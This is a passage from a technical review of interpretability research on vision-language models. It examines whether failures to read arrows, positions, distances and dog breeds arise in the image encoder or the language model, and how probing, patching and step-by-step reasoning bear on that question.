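If each of the four letters is correct equally often, a mismatch of 0.494 could mean that the model chose one letter 74% of the time. Training the language model removed most of this bias. A low mismatch doesn't imply high accuracy, because a model that guesses evenly among the letters also has a low mismatch. But the trained language model also paid more attention to the marked points, especially in layers 4 to 6, so it had probably learned which parts of the diagram to attend to.

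Training the same number of weights in the encoder and the language model doesn't give them an equal chance to improve. When only the encoder is trained, the training signal has to pass back through the unchanged language model. If that model makes little use of the relevant image patches, the encoder gets little signal about how to represent them better. The encoder's small gains therefore don't show that its output was already good enough.

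### Dog breeds, counts and positions

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, looked for the same kind of loss with linear probes. They averaged the vectors from the encoder, the adapter and the language model's output, trained a probe on each average, and compared the probes with the model's written answers. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B:

| Task | Guessing | Encoder | Adapter | Language model output | Written answer |
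|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 common objects | 6.7% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| 15 dog breeds | 6.7% | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Count from 1 to 4 | 25% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | 25% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

The encoder's output clearly distinguishes the dog breeds, but the model usually names the wrong one. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to the joint training of the adapter and language model, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's training examples at that stage concerned dog breeds. Increasing the size of LLaVA-NeXT's language model from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters helped somewhat, raising the accuracy of its written answers from 31.0% to 49.4%.

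The gap arises partly because the probes were trained on about 1,500 labelled photographs of these same breeds, while the language model had to rely on what it had already learned about their names and appearance. The drop at the language model's output is also hard to interpret. Probe accuracy there is close to the accuracy of the written answers, so the probe may only be detecting the answer the model is about to produce. The visual information could still be available in earlier layers or at the image tokens.

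The pattern reverses for positions, and Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses information about how objects are arranged. But the encoder's probe doesn't receive the question. If a dog is to the left of a cat, the correct answer is "left" when the question asks where the dog is relative to the cat, and "right" when it asks where the cat is relative to the dog. If the questions use both orders equally often, a probe without the question can at best tell a horizontal arrangement from a vertical one and guess between the two remaining answers, which gives 50% accuracy.

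The encoder probes for all five versions of LLaVA and BLIP tested on this task scored between 49.8% and 50.5%, almost exactly this limit. The probe on InstructBLIP's adapter, which takes in the question as well as the image, scored 57.0%, compared with 50.0% for BLIP-2's adapter, which doesn't take in the question. The low scores may therefore be due to the missing question, which makes them weak evidence against the finding by Cui and colleagues that encoders can supply the order of objects.

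### When the presence of two objects decides the answer

Even if the language model receives the right information, something else may outweigh it. Zhou (2026) tested this in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* with 355 pairs of building-site photographs. In each pair, the same worker is near an excavator in one image and far from it in the other, and the model has to answer "HAZARD" or "SAFE".

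Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified 74% of the far scenes as hazardous, and InternVL3.5-8B classified all of them as hazardous. Both models still responded to distance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the near scene a higher hazard score than the far one in 79% of pairs, and InternVL3.5-8B did so in 73%.

Zhou divides the hazard score S, which leads to "HAZARD" when positive, into three parts:

S = b + Δr + ε

Here r is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one, b is the average score for far scenes, Δ is the average effect of moving the worker closer, and ε is the remaining variation. For Qwen2.5-VL, b was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62, so the average score was already above zero for far scenes, and moving the worker closer raised it further. For InternVL3.5, b was 8.03 and Δ was only 1.03.

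Much of Qwen2.5-VL's offset came from the worker's presence. With the worker removed, the model labeled only 11% of the scenes hazardous. Adding a worker far from the excavator raised its score by 1.48, more than twice the effect of then moving the worker close. InternVL3.5 labeled every scene hazardous even without a worker. The excavator and the wording of the question were enough to produce that answer, so the presence of both objects can't fully explain its errors.

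Linear probes separated near scenes from far ones better than the models' answers did. In Qwen2.5-VL, a randomly chosen near scene scored higher than a randomly chosen far one 82% of the time with the probe and 68% of the time with the answer score. In InternVL3.5, the figures were 91% and 63%. Guessing would give 50%. Zhou concludes that the models encode the distance but give it too little weight.

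No single part of the language model seemed responsible for the false alarms. Switching off selected attention heads or individual neurons didn't selectively reduce them. But when Zhou altered Qwen2.5-VL's hidden states only when the probe indicated a distant worker, the model correctly cleared 57.5% of far scenes, compared with 35.5% when Zhou instead raised the threshold for "HAZARD" until the model detected the same share of near scenes.

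This explanation is less certain for ordinary photographs, because the distance probe scored 0.52 on 140 unedited images, barely better than guessing. The probe may have learned something specific to the edited scenes, or the models may encode distance less clearly when a scene is crowded.

A diagram could cause the same kind of error. GPT-4o named the same predator after Hou and colleagues deleted a food web's arrows, perhaps because it could answer from the labels alone. A better encoder wouldn't correct such an error if the model still gave the arrows too little weight.

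### Training Qwen3-VL to read arrows

Yoshida and colleagues also retrained Qwen3-VL 8B on 4,900 drawings of lettered graphs. They trained only the language model in one version, and both the language model and the encoder in the other. For both versions, they used LoRA to change parts of the attention layers. The final test used new drawings.

| Question | Before training | Language model trained | Both trained |
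|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of A | 95.5% | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Arrows into A | 53.7% | 71.1% | 63.8% |
| Arrows out of A | 40.6% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| Whether there is an arrow | 81.2% | 86.1% | 87.8% |
| Direction of the arrow | 53.9% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Path from A to B | 55.9% | 59.1% | 68.0% |

Training the language model alone raised accuracy on direction by 17 points. The unchanged encoder must therefore have supplied enough information for much higher accuracy than the original model achieved.

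Training both parts gave the best results on every question about the arrow between A and B and on paths. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that updating the encoder helps mainly where its original signals are weak. The 2-point gain on direction is weak evidence for this, since training both parts also lowered accuracy on the arrows into A by 7 points compared with training the language model alone. Differences of this size could come from chance variation between training runs. The 9-point gain on paths is more convincing, but the study did not train the encoder alone.

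Linear probe accuracy barely changed after training. Yoshida and colleagues infer that the model mainly learned to use signals it already had, but they note that linear probes may miss other changes. Part of the gain could also come from learning when to answer "forward" or "backward".

### Why an improvement can point to the wrong part

Suppose retraining the language model teaches it to read an arrow's direction. The encoder may have supplied the direction all along, and the language model wasn't using it. Or the encoder may have supplied only the letters and the arrowhead, and the language model has now learned to infer the direction from them. The improvement looks the same in both cases, but in the second, the language model is doing work that the encoder could have done.

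| What the encoder supplies | Retraining the language model | Retraining the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| The direction, which the language model doesn't use | can help | may help, by making the signal easier to use |
| The letters and arrowhead, but not the direction | can help, if the language model learns to combine them | can help, if the encoder learns to combine them |
| No information about which end has the arrowhead | can't teach the model to read the direction | can help |

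A gain from retraining the language model rules out only the last case. Retraining the encoder doesn't identify the fault either, even if it produces a gain, because the encoder may have learned to present information in a form that suits a weak language model. Fine-tuning whole models on scatter plots has the same problem, since any part may have changed to suit the others.

Only a test on new images can rule out the last case, because a language model could memorise the answers for its training images without learning to read arrows.

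### What a language model can restore

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found that language models can make up for a weakened encoder without retraining. They studied four LLaVA-style models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, all using the same 24-layer CLIP encoder. The test used 567 photographs of animals and people, with 2,840 marked parts such as ears, tails and legs.

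The researchers applied the logit lens to the image tokens for each part and recorded how highly the correct word ranked among all the words and word pieces in the model's vocabulary. With R for the rank and V for the size of the vocabulary, the score is

score = 1 − log R / log V

With a vocabulary of 32,000, the correct word scores 1 if it ranks first, 0.78 if it ranks tenth and 0.56 if it ranks hundredth. Each part gets the score of its best patch. LLaVA-1.5 13B averaged between 0.82 and 0.92 for the seven kinds of animal, including people, so the correct word was typically among the first few.

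They then blocked attention between the patches for a part and the rest of the image. The patches for a cat's ear could still exchange information with each other, but not with those for its head or body. The researchers did this in the encoder, in the language model, or in both. They report the effects as curves rather than exact scores:

| Where attention was blocked | Effect in LLaVA-1.5 13B |
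|---|---|
| Language model only | scores fell slightly |
| Encoder only | scores fell at first, then largely recovered through the language model's layers |
| Both | scores fell sharply and recovered little |

Most of the processing that relates a part to the rest of the animal normally happens in the encoder. When the encoder can't do this, the language model does much of it instead. This is notable because an image token in the language model can use information only from earlier tokens, and for an ear near the top of a photograph, the tokens for most of the cat come later.

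When the researchers blocked attention in only the last six encoder layers, LLaVA-1.5 13B recovered almost completely, but a gap remained in the 7-billion-parameter models. Blocking the last 12 layers caused a more lasting loss, and blocking the last 18 was almost as harmful as blocking all 24.

The comparison by Takishita and colleagues points to layers 7 to 18 as the main source of the context that the language model couldn't restore. Once attention was blocked in layers 7 to 24, leaving it intact in the first six made almost no difference. The researchers instead infer that the first six layers extract basic visual features that the language model can't replace. Those layers may still matter when later layers can build on them.

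The score may also overstate how well the language model identifies the part. The rest of the cat remains visible in the other patches, so the language model could raise the rank of "ear", "tail" and "leg" everywhere once it detects a cat. This would raise the score even if the model couldn't distinguish between the parts. Comparing the rank of the correct word with the ranks of the words for other cat parts would test this.

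Even with this limitation, the experiment shows why removing a part is an unreliable way to measure its normal role. Blocking attention in both parts shows that the encoder normally contributes a great deal of context, but blocking it only in the encoder and looking only at the final layers might have suggested that the encoder contributes little. Conversely, the small effect of blocking the language model doesn't mean that it can't combine visual information, since it usually doesn't need to for this task.

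### Training the encoder instead

A language model can't restore information that the encoder has lost completely. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (2026) reports a possible example with assembly instructions. In three of four models, linear probes on the encoder's output for pairs of video frames scored between 48.9% and 52.8%, about chance. The encoders also didn't give matching diagrams and video clips similar vectors. These tests could miss information encoded nonlinearly.

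In their experiment with CLIP and arrows, Terashita and colleagues tried to improve the encoder. They suspected that ordinary training lets models rely on labels and layout instead of reading the arrows. In their examples, GPT-4o could describe a diagram when its arrows followed a conventional top-down order or its labels suggested the relationships, but failed when the diagram had neither cue.

Their training drawings removed both cues. The nodes were labeled with arbitrary letters, the edges were generated randomly, and the layout started from random positions, so the same graph could look quite different in two drawings.

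This training raised linear probe accuracy far more for an arrow's direction than for whether two nodes were joined. It also helped the encoder recognise the same graph in a new layout. Terashita and colleagues used one drawing to search about 10,000 others for the same graph. Training raised mean average precision from 0.131 to 0.996 for the larger model and from 0.067 to 0.973 for the smaller one. This search requires more than matching the positions of the letters, but an encoder could often find the right graph without representing every arrow.

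The two trained encoders look almost equally good on the direction probe and the search. But when the researchers trained GPT-2 to list the arrows from each encoder's output, the results were very different:

| Encoder | Direction probe | F1 for GPT-2's list of arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP, as released | 51.8% | 0.413 |
| Smaller CLIP, after training | 85.7% | 0.516 |
| Larger CLIP, as released | 50.9% | 0.668 |
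| Larger CLIP, after training | 86.0% | 0.966 |

GPT-2 did better with the larger encoder before arrow training than with the smaller encoder after it, although the probe results suggest the opposite. A linear probe is therefore a poor guide to how much a language model can learn to extract from an encoder. The smaller encoder may lack details needed for a full list, or it may hold them in a form that GPT-2 can't easily use.

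Terashita and colleagues may be right that the encoder is the bottleneck for GPT-2, but GPT-2 is far smaller than the language models in current vision-language models. The gain in Qwen3-VL shows that a larger language model can learn to read direction better from an unchanged encoder, though the two studies use different encoders and tests. Terashita and colleagues also did not put their trained encoder into a full vision-language model.

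A more direct comparison would use the original and the arrow-trained CLIP in the same vision-language model, each with the language model either left unchanged or retrained on arrows. The adapter would have to be retrained in all four versions, since the new encoder produces different vectors. If the arrow-trained encoder corrected the answers with the language model unchanged, the original language model must have been able to use arrow direction once it received it in a suitable form.

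If retraining the language model also fixed the answers with the original encoder, the language model might have started using an existing direction signal or learned to combine the letters and arrowhead itself. Swapping the two nodes' patches between drawings could show which. Researchers would need to do this both before and after retraining, because retraining may change where the model works out the answer.

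## When visual information becomes usable inside the language model

A language model passes its input through a fixed series of layers, so visual information can arrive intact but be of little use if it becomes readable too late. If an image token becomes readable only in layer 20, it can't help with a step the model performs in layer 10. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found signs of this delay by comparing how three models answer the same question about a picture and about a text. Models can partly get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, because every word they write goes through all the layers again.

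### The same question about a picture and about a text

Nikankin and colleagues prepared five kinds of question, each in a picture version and a text version. In one kind, the model is given either a picture of four coloured objects or a list of their colours in order, and has to name the colour of one object, such as the third from the left. In the others, it has to count objects, do a sum, recall a fact about a person or landmark, or judge the mood of a scene. Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B mostly did better on the text version. Gemma 3, for example, named the right colour 76.1% of the time from text but 46.0% from a picture.

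To find the source of this gap, the researchers looked for the circuit behind each version, meaning the smallest set of components that does most of the work. A component is an attention head or a single unit of a feed-forward network, at one position in the input. They paired each question with another that had a different answer. For every component, they estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would shift if that component's output came from the other run. They then kept the most important components, replaced the outputs of all the rest with those from the other run, and measured

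faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

Here D is the score of the right answer minus the score of the other question's answer. D_full is the value of D in the intact model, D_circuit is its value when only the circuit is intact, and D_none is its value when every component is replaced. The circuit is the smallest set of components with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, it contained 7% of them for text and 15% for pictures.

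The picture and text circuits for the same task share few components. After a correction for chance, the overlap was 12% at the positions of the question and 38% at the last position, where the model produces its answer. It was close to zero at the positions that hold the picture or its description.

Different components can do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues also swapped parts between the circuits. Faithfulness stayed high when they swapped the components that process the question or those that produce the answer, but fell to the level of randomly chosen components when they swapped those that process the picture or the description. This last test is cruder than the others because an image patch has no counterpart in a list of words, so the researchers had to ignore positions. Still, the results suggest that the gap arises mainly in how the models process the picture.

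### Copying late image tokens into earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues next measured how closely the image tokens resemble the matching description. For each image token in a layer, they measured its similarity to the most similar text token from the description in the same layer, then averaged the results. The average rose slowly and became high only in later layers.

By the last few layers, the text positions have already collected much of the visual information they need. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced parts of the computation at the image tokens with averages. Accuracy fell little when the replacements covered only the first few or last few layers, but much more when they reached the middle ones. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, the model received an image of random noise, but the hidden states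 at its text positions were copied from a run with the real image. The model could still recover the right answer, so those hidden states must have held enough visual information.

If the image tokens improve too late, making the improved versions available earlier should help. Nikankin and colleagues tested this with a method called back-patching. For counting in Qwen2-VL 7B, the best version worked roughly like this:

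1. Run the model on the picture and the question, and record the hidden states of all image tokens around layer 20.
2. Run the model again on the same input.
3. Around layer 15 of this second run, replace the hidden states of the image tokens with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue to its answer. In the following layers, the text positions draw on image tokens that have already been through layer 20.

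Accuracy on pictures rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between pictures and text. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test that uses photographs, the three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points.

Copying the late image tokens back gives the text positions a more processed version of the image while they are still collecting information. Missing information can't explain these gains, because the image comes before the question and the model therefore computes the late image tokens entirely from the earlier ones.

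The copied tokens go through several layers twice, so the gains could still come from the extra processing rather than from a closer resemblance to text. As a control, the researchers applied back-patching to the text versions, where it gave smaller gains than for images in about 79% of cases. But text often left less room for improvement. Before back-patching, Qwen2-VL scored 99.2% on sums in text and 67.6% on sums in pictures. Repeating the procedure up to ten times lowered accuracy in all but one combination of model and task, so more processing doesn't help indefinitely.

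The average also hides large differences between tasks:

| Question | Model | From text | From a picture | Gain from back-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour by place in the row | Qwen2-VL 7B | 86.8% | 74.2% | +0.6 |
| Colour by place in the row | Pixtral 12B | 77.4% | 80.6% | +4.0 |
| Colour by place in the row | Gemma 3 12B | 76.1% | 46.0% | +1.5 |
| Fact about a person or landmark | Qwen2-VL 7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | +0.3 |
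| Fact about a person or landmark | Pixtral 12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | +2.4 |
| Fact about a person or landmark | Gemma 3 12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | +1.8 |
| Mood of a scene | Qwen2-VL 7B | 97.4% | 92.6% | +2.1 |
| Mood of a scene | Pixtral 12B | 98.3% | 69.7% | +17.8 |
| Mood of a scene | Gemma 3 12B | 98.7% | 92.6% | +5.5 |

Back-patching closed only about 5% of the gap in Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3 on the task most like reading a diagram, which is finding a colour by its place in a row. Pixtral gained 4 points on that task even though it already did better with pictures than with text. Without Pixtral's result on moods, the average gain across all tasks and models would be about 3.7 points. The researchers tried hundreds of combinations of layers for each model and task and reported the best one, so chance probably contributed to the smaller gains.

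### How late the image tokens really are

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) suggests that image tokens may already resemble text when they enter the language model. The researchers compared image tokens with the hidden states of words in about 3 million captions, taken from several layers of the language model. Image tokens at the input mostly resembled words from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, so a comparison within the same layer misses the resemblance. Across 15 models, the closest words described the image sensibly for 68% of image tokens, compared with 24% using the logit lens.

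Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens change little from layer to layer. The rising similarity that Nikankin and colleagues measured could therefore come partly from the text, which starts as isolated words and takes several layers to reach a comparable stage. This would not explain why back-patching helps, so the later image tokens must still be more useful in some way. Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the resemblances they found between image patches and words affect the models' answers. A patch that resembles the word "clocks" is also a much simpler case than one that shows which end of a line has an arrowhead.

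*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026), a small study of the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma, found that copying early image tokens into the last layers barely affected the output. This appears to support the view that image tokens hardly change, but the result would be the same if those layers no longer used the image tokens.

The layer at which visual information becomes usable also depends on the model. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked models for facts about people, places and things in photographs, counting only cases where the model could name what was shown. They trained linear probes on the question's tokens to identify what was pictured. The probes did poorly until the middle or late layers in three LLaVA models, but did well from the earliest layers in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

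Late recognition matters because language models usually look up facts about a named thing in their early layers. Venhoff and colleagues gave the original text-only model the name in writing, then copied the outputs of its early layers into the LLaVA models. This corrected 35% of the errors they tested, compared with 16% for copying the same outputs to random positions and 13% for back-patching. Back-patching is therefore not a general remedy for late recognition, perhaps because image-token representations from later layers still lack a form that the early layers can use.

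### Reading the letters on the nodes

To find the arrow between A and B, a model also has to match the letters in the question with those in the drawing. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for the layers where text in an image matters most. They took photographs that contained text, made copies with the text painted out, and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. From these differences they extracted a few main directions p(i), then removed them from the hidden states at one layer at a time:

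h′ = h − Σ (h·p(i)) p(i)

Text reading was most sensitive at layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-VL 4B, layer 8 of 32 in Phi-4, and layer 2 of 36 in InternVL3.5 4B. Steinberg and Gal attribute the difference to how the encoder and the language model are joined. Qwen3-VL keeps adding visual features in the first three layers of its language model, which may delay text reading, while the other two models receive all visual features at the input.

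The models also differ in training, and the pattern doesn't hold for every kind of image. The order of the models is reversed on infographics, which are closer to diagrams than street signs are. The most sensitive layer for infographics was layer 4 in Qwen3-VL 4B, layer 10 in Phi-4 and layer 17 in InternVL3.5. A result about timing in one model may therefore not hold for another model or another kind of image.

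Yoshida and colleagues mainly studied Qwen3-VL 8B in their arrow experiments. In that model, text in photographs mattered most at layer 17 of 36. If the model also matches node letters at that layer, only about half its layers remain for following the line and finding the arrowhead. But linear probes of the encoder could already link node A's colour to its letter, so the model may be able to locate the nodes earlier.

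### Simple judgments and their combination

Reading an arrow requires several judgments at once, and models that make each one well may still fail to combine them. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) studied this in *From Perception to Integration*, using two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma 4 models. They separately tested whether the models could identify the colour of a marked shape, which side has more dots, where one object lies relative to another, and what shape is partly hidden. In a composite task, the models had to say which side of a picture has more red circles, with 8 to 12 partly hidden red and blue shapes on each side.

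The composite pictures come in pairs that differ only in which shapes are red, so that the correct side changes. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both pictures right. The first five rows give accuracy without written reasoning:

| Task | Guessing | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the marked shape | 25% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
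| Side with more dots | 50% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 72.4% | 86.5% |
| Relative position | 25% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 89.5% |
| Partly hidden shape | 25% | 76.8% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 72.9% |
| Composite, single pictures | 50% | 58.5% | 66.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Composite, pairs, no reasoning | 25% | 26.0% | 36.0% | 7.0% | 15.0% |
| Composite, pairs, with reasoning | 25% | 67.0% | 89.0% | 57.0% | 34.0% |

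Without reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B got 52% of the pictures right but only 7% of the pairs. These figures imply that it chose the same side for both pictures in 90% of pairs, so it was hardly responding to the red circles.

The models' individual judgments are too unreliable to establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that combining judgments is harder than making them. The models identified a partly hidden shape about 78% of the time. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would identify 16 shapes without a mistake only about 2% of the time. A model can pick the correct side without identifying every shape, but many small errors could account for much of the difficulty.

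The researchers also found that linear probes could predict the answers to the four simple judgments from the models' averaged image tokens at several depths. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers swapped the image tokens between two matching pictures with different answers. In early and middle layers, this swap moved the model's scores towards the other picture's answer more often than a control swap did. At the last layer they tested, the swap no longer consistently outperformed the control, although probes could still decode some of the judgments there.

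We would expect this mismatch if the text positions had already collected the information. The evidence is limited, because each test used only 18 to 75 pairs and measured how often the scores moved, not how often the answer changed.

When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the average share of composite pairs they got right rose from 21.0% to 61.8%. Gemma-4-12B improved on pairs, but its accuracy on single pictures fell slightly, from 57.5% to 54.5%. It ran out of space in 84 of 200 attempts. If the 54.5% counts those attempts as errors, the model was right in about 94% of the attempts it finished, although those may have been easier.

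Xu and colleagues then cut the written reasoning short at several points and made each model choose a side. The choices were not consistently accurate before any reasoning, but by the end they were accurate in all four models. The right answer was often available before the end, though later in Gemma-4-E4B than in the others. This analysis left out pairs in which either attempt failed to reach an answer, so it probably describes the easier cases.

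The researchers used this finding to train a detector that stops the reasoning once the model seems ready to answer. On MMStar, a general test of visual questions, average reasoning length fell by 79% and accuracy rose by 3 points. Much of the benefit came from questions on which the model would otherwise have run out of space before finishing. For Qwen3.5-4B, early stopping produced 96 more correct answers on those questions but 95 fewer on questions it would have finished, so the later reasoning was still useful for some questions.

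### Writing the steps down

Longer answers also give a model more computation, so an improvement doesn't prove that the written words themselves helped. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested this by blocking attention from the answer's tokens to the image tokens partway through an answer, while leaving all earlier hidden states in place. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL 32B, larger than most models in experiments of this kind.

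In one task, the model had to count the objects of a given colour. When it answered with only a number, blocking its access to the image after it had processed the question did not reduce accuracy, so the question's tokens evidently already contained the information it needed. When it reasoned step by step, blocking access from the start of the answer lowered accuracy. The loss was about a third smaller if the block began after 32 tokens of the answer, and only a small loss remained if it began after 64.

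The effect of cutting off the image depended on what the text contained. When the researchers supplied a list of every object's colour, shape and place, cutting off the image did no harm at any point. A list without the colours didn't prevent the harm. In a related task, they replaced the image information with that of another picture partway through the answer. If they did this before the model had written down the colours it needed, its count shifted towards the count for the other picture. Replacing the information later had less effect.

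The hidden states of the text evidently carry visual information that the words don't express. Osaka and colleagues compared answers that began with identical words but differed in whether the question's tokens had access to the image. Cutting off the image later still affected the two sets of answers differently.

Venhoff and colleagues found that a model can also compensate for late recognition by writing out its reasoning. Once it has written the name of a pictured landmark, that name enters the first layer as ordinary text and can trigger the usual recall of facts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Pixtral 12B's accuracy from 36% to 48%, while its text-only counterpart rose from 41% to 45%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B rose from 28% to 43%. LLaVA-1.5 7B didn't benefit, and its answers often became less orderly.

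Some researchers have tried to let models reason in pictures instead, by having them generate a few vectors that represent an intermediate image. So far, these vectors seem to have little effect. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems by removing the vectors or replacing them with zeros, random noise or vectors from an unrelated image. On two visual tests, at least one of these changes always left accuracy within 2 points of normal.

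One reason is that the training examples mostly used crops of the original picture as intermediate images, so the vectors added no information to the picture. Viveiros and colleagues therefore trained one system on puzzles about rotated shapes, with intermediate images that showed the rotation. The system could use a helpful intermediate image, solving 86% of the puzzles when it received vectors made from the correct one. But it couldn't produce useful vectors itself, and solved only 33% with those it generated, where guessing scores 25%.

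Writing out steps in words seems to move part of the work from the hidden layers into the text, at least for counting and for recalling facts. The model still has to read each item from the image before writing it down, and a misreading carries over into every later step, as when Llama 3.2 calculated distances correctly from wrong coordinates. Written steps also don't always improve accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL 32B did no better with them than without them on TallyQA, a set of counting questions about photographs.

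The closest evidence on arrows comes from Guo and colleagues, whose trained version of Qwen3-VL 8B read connections more accurately when it wrote out the nodes first. Once the nodes are in the text, the model no longer has to find them all and trace every line at the same time. But it still has to work out in its hidden layers which end of each line has the arrowhead.
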